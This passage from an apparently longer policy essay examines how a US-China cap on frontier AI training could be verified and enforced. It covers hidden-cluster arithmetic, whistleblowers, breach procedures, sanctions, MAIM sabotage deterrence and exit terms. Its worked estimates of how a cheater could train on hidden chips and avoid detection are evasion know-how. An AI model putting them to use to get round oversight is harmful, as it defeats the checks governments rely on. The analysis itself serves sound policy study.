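These devices also have to be attached to chips that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence of everything that enters and leaves a cluster, but it does not propose a way to find undeclared chips.

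### Power use and satellite images

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them therefore needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can detect the building, the cooling equipment, the power lines and the heat.

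Satellite monitoring already works, and it doesn't require the host country to let anyone in. The MIRI draft would forbid countries to hide their sites from each other's satellites, as the 1972 US-Soviet treaty on missile defences did. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* suggests borrowing from the systems banks use against money laundering, and monitoring key points in AI infrastructure for signs that someone is preparing a large training run.

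Satellite images can't show which model is being trained in a building, and they are little help in finding small sites. Sixteen H100 chips need about 22 kilowatts, less than one fast charger for electric cars. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become very difficult below 100.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

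Reports from people who work on a secret project may be the best way to find it. The MIRI draft would protect these people from retaliation, cancel any contract that forbade them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an American programme that gives people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

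The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each of n people has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 87% for a project of 200 people, about the number credited on DeepSeek's V3 paper, and 18% for a project of 20. The 1% is invented, and a government would choose people for their loyalty, but the example shows why a small project is much less likely to be exposed by a whistleblower than a large one. AI systems that do the work of researchers would make secret projects smaller.

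Inspectors could also interview scientists and officials, as they can under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A trained liar might get through an interview, and Scher notes that polygraphs have not been shown to be reliable for screening. Interviews might also reveal military or commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty. But interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, so governments could set them up now.

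### How much a small hidden cluster could do

Suppose a country declares all its large data centres but hides two servers with eight H100s each. The time the servers need for a training run is:

t = C / (n × s × u)

Here C is the compute for the run, n is the number of chips, s is each chip's speed and u is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that u is 50%, which they consider optimistic but realistic. Sixteen H100s would do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, in 7.3 days, and the 10²⁴ cap in two years.

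Two years may not be safe, because methods improve. Historically, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a hidden cluster that would take time t to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run today could match that run's capability in t / 3ʸ after y years.

| Hidden H100s | With the original methods | After one year of progress | After two years | After three years |
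|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 8 months | 81 days | 27 days |
| 100 | 117 days | 39 days | 13 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 days | 31 hours | 10 hours |

A cheater with 16 chips would finish soonest by waiting almost nine months for better methods and then training for eleven. That takes about 20 months in all, compared with 24 if training started immediately. One big invention could shorten the time much more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, and an equal gain would reduce two years of training to about 100 days.

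The cluster of 1,000 chips is the most worrying because it could reach the cap in 12 days and nobody knows whether intelligence agencies would find it. A country might also spread its chips over many small sites, though slow connections between them would make training less efficient. Consumer chips would be a poor substitute because, when hundreds are linked, they lose much of their computing power to delays and lack of memory, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

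A cheater could also download an open-weight model and train it further. Sixteen H100s would reach the draft's limit for further training, 10²³ FLOP, in 73 days. Their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory could hold smaller open models but not the largest. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs more than twice that much memory at one byte per parameter.

A developer could reach the cap without building something dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expected trouble with 2025 methods. Better methods shrink that margin every year, and the draft came out more than a year ago.

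Plan A would tolerate far more hidden compute. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5% would be 30,000. On the same assumptions, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. The AI Futures Project nevertheless estimates that a secret project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have so little compute compared with the legal projects. MIRI replies, in effect, that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. The disagreement is about what people fear. The share matters most if the danger is falling behind a rival, but the absolute number matters more if a small group could lose control of a powerful model on its own.

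### Checking research as well as training

A limit on compute stays effective longer if methods stop improving, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research. But research is much harder to monitor than training. According to a study that Scher cites, about half of the new methods in DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3 came from work that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 without monitoring.

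Inspectors would still have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Only a few people can push the frontier forward, probably thousands or tens of thousands, and most of them would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort put into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

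Even the top of that range would help a great deal. If progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its usual rate, three years of progress would cut the 16-chip cluster's time from 731 days to about 526, rather than to 27.

Scher lists 28 ways to check on research or prevent it. He thinks automatic methods are the most promising for known companies. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only signs of banned work, so that human inspectors would not see the rest. Another could look for banned research in what people ask AI models to do. Inspectors could also place auditors in the company or make it register its research plans in advance.

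One of the most useful checks would catch secret research when someone tried to use it. A team might develop a new method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large data centre to get the full benefit. If inspectors had to approve the code for every large run, they could ask where an unfamiliar method came from. This check would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre, and Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem.

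AI-run research makes that problem worse. A secret project today needs both chips and skilled people, but once AI systems can do the research, chips may be enough. An automated project would have almost nobody for inspectors to interview and very few potential whistleblowers. The MIRI draft mainly restricts training, on the view in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. By September 2026 Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. A treaty signed now would probably have to control how companies use their best models, and inspectors know less about checking that than about checking training.

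Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research. It would slow the search for better methods but publish the results, so that neither country could gain a secret advantage. In the discussion below the announcement of *AI 2040*, a critic objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. Kokotajlo replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for everyone to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not stop either government from running the new method without the other knowing. Publishing seems better for building trust between Washington and Beijing, but it also gives everyone else methods that need less compute.

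### Which checks Beijing and Washington might accept

Neither government has said which of these checks it would allow, so the best guide is how each has behaved. Both already use satellites and spies, which don't require the other side's permission.

Shared safety tests look like the easiest next step. Chinese state media have suggested joint testing, and Bessent has talked about exchanging best practices. But a fair testing rule would require more new access from American companies than from Chinese ones. American officials can already download Zhipu's or Moonshot's weights and test them on their own servers, while Chinese officials can't do that with Claude or GPT. The new access would help meet Beijing's demand for proof that the rules bind American laboratories. Washington might dislike it for the same reason, especially after keeping its own testing framework secret.

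The governments could probably exchange lists of their largest data centres too, since each must already know where most of the other's are. A full register would be much harder, because Beijing would have to disclose its smuggled chips and both governments would have to disclose military and intelligence computers. The MIRI draft allows more limited physical access to sensitive sites, but each side would wonder what the other was doing there.

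Beijing seems unlikely to accept monitoring built into chips if an American company designs the monitoring. Chinese regulators were already suspicious of Nvidia's H20, and Washington would presumably distrust Huawei's chips just as much. Both governments are more likely to accept taps and meters outside the chip, because engineers from both countries could take them apart before anyone installed them.

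It would be harder to persuade Washington to accept inspectors inside the laboratories. American companies have more advanced methods, so they have more to lose if an inspector passes on what he sees.

The checks on people are probably the least acceptable. Beijing could easily monitor its own scientists, but it would likely regard foreign asylum and rewards for whistleblowers as an invitation to defect. In the United States, a ban on publishing research could conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

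These methods may all fail for military AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to checking AI in mobile devices such as weapons. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an understanding about keeping humans involved in military decisions, which is therefore one of the hardest promises to check.

Even perfect checks would not settle which country stays ahead. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A makes a deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The MIRI draft has a similar problem, because it would end the American lead in AI models while freezing China's disadvantage in chips. A rule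 on testing and release avoids most of this dispute, since both countries could keep competing to build better models.

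## What could be done about a breach

Suppose Washington and Beijing have capped training runs, and American satellites find a large unregistered data centre in western China. No court or police force has power over both governments, so they would have only the procedure in their agreement and whatever pressure each could apply by itself. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a detailed procedure for this, which gives a fair idea of what could happen next.

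### From suspicion to withdrawal

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | The country with the suspicion | A reply in 36 hours and an explanation in 5 days |
| Inspection | The treaty's council, by consensus | Access within 24 hours of the decision |
| Finding of a breach | The council | No deadline |
| Penalty | The council can call for one, but each country imposes its own | No deadline |
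| Suspension | The injured country, under ordinary treaty law | Usually three months' notice |
| Withdrawal | The country that wants to leave | 12 months' notice |

A government that suspects a breach can first ask about it privately. This takes little effort, and many suspicions have innocent explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission for such questions in 1972. Because AI moves quickly, Scher and colleagues would allow five days for a reply, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but that still gives a cheater five days' warning.

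A country that finds the explanation unconvincing could ask for an inspection, but the suspected country could veto it and would also have to approve the inspectors. If everyone cooperated, inspectors could be on site about a week after the first query, which is fast enough to catch a training run like that of DeepSeek's V3, which took nearly two months. But a government with something to hide would probably not cooperate.

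The council would have the same trouble ruling that a breach had occurred. At first its only members would be the United States and China, so a majority would require both to agree. Adding members would help only if Washington and Beijing accepted being outvoted. An appeal to the UN Security Council would fail too, because each has a veto there.

In practice, each government would decide for itself whether the other had broken the limits. An American president might announce a breach by showing satellite pictures on television. That could still be useful if it persuaded the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments to join the penalties, since their companies make much of what China needs.

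### How quickly each penalty would work

| Penalty | When it could affect a training run | Cost to the country imposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off rented compute | Within hours or days | Its cloud companies lose rent |
| Stopping chip sales | After months | Its chipmakers lose sales, and foreign rivals gain customers |
| Financial sanctions | Within weeks for a company that needs foreign money, perhaps never for a state project | Small for a laboratory, very large for a major bank |
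| Tariffs | Probably after the run has ended | Higher prices and retaliation |
| Closing markets | After months, through lost revenue | Its customers lose cheap services |
| Matching the breach | Never | Both countries are now racing |

**Chips.** A supply ban can work quickly. In April 2018 Washington stopped American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. Trump then stepped in to save the company, which paid a $1 billion fine and was buying American parts again by July.

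A laboratory is less exposed to a chip ban than ZTE was to its supply ban, because it already has the chips for its current training run. Suppose a country imports all its new chips and its stock would normally grow 3.3-fold a year, as the world's does. After t years without deliveries, the country would have 1/3.3ᵗ of the chips it would otherwise have had, which is 26% fewer after three months and 70% fewer after a year. A ban would therefore have little effect on a training run already under way, but would severely limit the one after next.

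A ban on chip sales to China would cost the US little now, because China accounts for only about 2% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. If a treaty reopened the Chinese market, a ban would hurt both sides more. An owner can switch off rented compute in the middle of a run, unlike chips it has sold, but a cheater would presumably use its own chips for the banned work.

The US Treasury can freeze a company's American assets and cut it off from dollar payments in a day. This is a much greater threat to MiniMax, which has foreign customers and shareholders, than to DeepSeek. Sanctions on a large Chinese bank would hurt Beijing, but they would also hurt everyone who trades with China. When Washington put sanctions on the Russian aluminium producer Rusal in 2018, aluminium prices rose by about 30% in two weeks, and the Treasury soon began to back down.

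Tariffs are even less precise. Trump raised them to 145% on most Chinese goods in April 2025 and cut them sharply in mid-May, after both economies had begun to suffer. A secret training run could have continued throughout. Closing a market to Chinese AI services would hurt Kuaishou if its video generator, Kling, lost subscribers, but it would barely affect a military laboratory with no customers.

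If the United States broke the limits, China could not withhold advanced chips from it. China's quickest penalty would be cutting off rare earths, which can stop foreign factories within weeks but wouldn't stop a data centre already running.

The injured country could also match the breach by starting a banned training run of its own. This threat is credible because a government that feels cheated would want to do it anyway. It would worry Beijing in particular, since the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. But it's a poor remedy if the danger is loss of control, because it would create a second dangerous project.

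None of these penalties would reliably stop a training run before it finished. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. It adds that a reputation is worth most to a country that expects to keep gaining from trade, and that such gains are uncertain if one country has much stronger AI than the others.

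Some researchers would therefore build the penalty into the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, but they left both out of the draft. A country could also put its own assets at risk. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres if their owner breaks its promise.

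These devices could act within minutes, so a false alarm could do enormous damage before anyone had time to check it. A country could also train new systems without one, so inspectors would have to look for those too. It's also hard to imagine the Pentagon or the People's Liberation Army accepting a device that a rival might learn to trigger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal relies on the threat of attacking the AI project itself. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

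*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains the reasoning behind MAIM. A country with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, perhaps even overcoming their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every country expected this, none would gain much by trying. MAIM threatens preemptive action, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack.

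The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems develop their successors without human help. A rival would respond to a breach in stages, starting with covert sabotage and keeping military strikes as a last resort, to give the other side chances to back down. Under the proposal, governments would also explain these stages to each other, let each other see into their data centres, build them away from cities and avoid fortifying them heavily.

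The threat works only if a government can tell when its rival has crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it often could not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and better use of data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government that missed a breakthrough could lose decisively to its rival, and a false alarm could start a war.

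False alarms could be common. If 10 out of 200 projects breached the limits and intelligence agencies judged each project correctly 90% of the time, they would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous projects and 19 of the 190 harmless ones, so about two thirds of their alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever breaches are rare. And if each side fears that the other is about to strike, it has a reason to strike first.

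MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, since developers can return to a saved copy of the model and replace damaged equipment. In the war games its author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. A delay may not deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake. The other side would then have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

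Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The objection is that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

Governments could also make their projects harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if covert and cyber methods stopped working, only the threat of military attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

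Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone has endorsed MAIM. They think clear stages and better communication would make a premature attack less likely. They also argue that red lines can be somewhat vague, just as nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. They think a recursion would probably take months or years, which would leave time to act, but MIRI's author thinks it might happen too fast for that.

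Governments may consider sabotage even if every think tank advises against it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether, when and how to intervene against a Chinese project close to human-level AI. It also warns that there may be no clear moment when such AI arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that anyone would start a preventive war: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

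The threat would make more sense as a last resort within a treaty than as a substitute for one. A treaty can ban something that happens earlier and is easier to detect, such as keeping a large number of chips in an undeclared building, which leaves time for other penalties. MIRI recommends this kind of ban, and its draft treaty allows a member to use force if milder measures fail. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the action was measured and aimed only at the dangerous project. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to keep that promise after an attack on its own territory.

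Two of Rehman's co-authors, Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, have suggested ways to reduce the temptation to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, which they think would deter conflict without disrupting American progress. But a project that can survive sabotage can also survive sabotage meant to enforce a treaty, so a government can't fully pursue both resilience and this kind of enforcement.

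### How exit terms affect who joins and stays

A country is more willing to sign an agreement if it can leave, but an easy exit makes the agreement less useful to everyone else. Finke thinks the option to leave matters especially for AI because governments may change their minds about its risks and benefits faster than in other fields. A government that feels trapped may also decide to cheat.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap on training. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events made staying too dangerous.

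The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

The reasoning applies better to a new competitor than to the United States or China, because either country could prepare a training run during the notice period and start it on existing chips the day the period ended.

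A fixed end date also weakens the threat to match a breach. Take the earlier two-player example, in which joint restraint is worth 4, racing alone 5 and a race between both countries 2, and treat these as payoffs per month. A cheater gains an extra 1 each month until the other side finds out and starts racing too, and then loses 2 each month until the agreement would have ended. If R months remain and discovery takes m months, cheating pays when

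m > 2(R − m), or m > 2R/3

To come out ahead, the cheater would have to stay hidden for more than 40 months if five years were left, but for just over eight months if one year were left. Members should therefore settle the extension well before the deadline. The example also assumes that a cheater can be made to lose later. If a few months of secret work brought a permanent advantage, a member could gain by cheating at any time.

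Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. Their treaty has no end date, and a country that left would have to remove its large groups of AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. This closes the loophole in Finke's plan, but it would deter both governments from joining. A country determined to leave might also ignore this requirement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and UN sanctions haven't stopped its programme.

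### Lessons from three older agreements

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of five naval powers' warships and guns. Japan and Italy built some cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit while reporting that they complied. Japan then gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

The R Street Institute thinks this left Japan better off than the other powers, which had planned their navies around the limits. Finke considers the treaty a relative success, partly because nobody could leave for more than a decade. Both readings are reasonable. The two-year notice period gave the other powers some protection, since a battleship took about four years to build. In AI, two years is long enough to train several generations of models, so a country that had prepared secretly could get far ahead during a much shorter notice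 period.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made joining more attractive than staying out. Members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. Poorer members got extra time and, from 1991, money to switch to substitutes. When Russia admitted in the 1990s that it could not meet its deadline, other members helped it close its factories and limited its exports. Every country has joined, and none has left.

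Chips could play a similar role in an AI agreement, because members could sell them to each other and refuse to sell to outsiders. But chemical companies could make money from substitutes for the banned products, whereas an AI laboratory that gives up a stronger model has no comparable substitute to sell.

**US-Soviet arms control** shows that rivals who distrust each other can keep an agreement going through a serious breach. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Moscow denied the breach for years. Washington kept complaining but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviets admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

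Washington could safely wait because one radar could not overturn the nuclear balance, but six years of secret frontier training might do so in AI. The two governments also owned their missiles and radars, while private companies build most frontier AI.

### Companies that disobey their own governments

A government may not know about a breach it is responsible for. Moonshot or OpenAI could run a banned experiment in secret, or label it as something else. The MIRI draft makes each country responsible for everyone in its territory and requires it to punish banned research.

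Foreign officials would struggle to tell a disobedient company from one with secret government support. The best evidence would be what the government did once it knew about the breach. Washington and Beijing could agree in advance that a breach by a company would bring no penalties on its country if the government stopped the training run, let inspectors in and secured the model's weights within a few days. This would also give governments a reason to report their own companies.

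China has dealt with a similar breach under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Beijing could act even faster against an AI laboratory. But other countries could detect the CFC-11 because it drifted across borders, and they couldn't detect an AI model on a company's own servers that way.

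Washington would face more legal obstacles. It has used export controls to restrict a model's release, but it would probably need a new law to quickly stop a training run inside the United States and survive a court challenge. Beijing would be sensible to ask for that law before signing an agreement.

### Developers in other countries

An agreement between the United States and China would hold back only their own companies. Scher and colleagues think developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A Chinese or American laboratory might also set up in a country with cheap electricity and no limits, or hire people there to operate its chips remotely. The MIRI draft would forbid members to help such a project.

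The United States and China would have far more power over these countries than over each other. Nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, and China makes the main alternatives. Together, the two governments could refuse to supply anyone outside the agreement and offer chips and computing services to countries that joined. Neither would have a reason to veto Security Council sanctions, although Britain, France or Russia might. France would be an awkward case because it has a veto and is home to the AI developer Mistral.

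The pressure would have to start early, because once a country had enough chips, a supply ban would only slow its next expansion. Its developers could also build on open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the country then approached the frontier, the United States and China would have to choose between stopping it by force and loosening their own limits to stay ahead.
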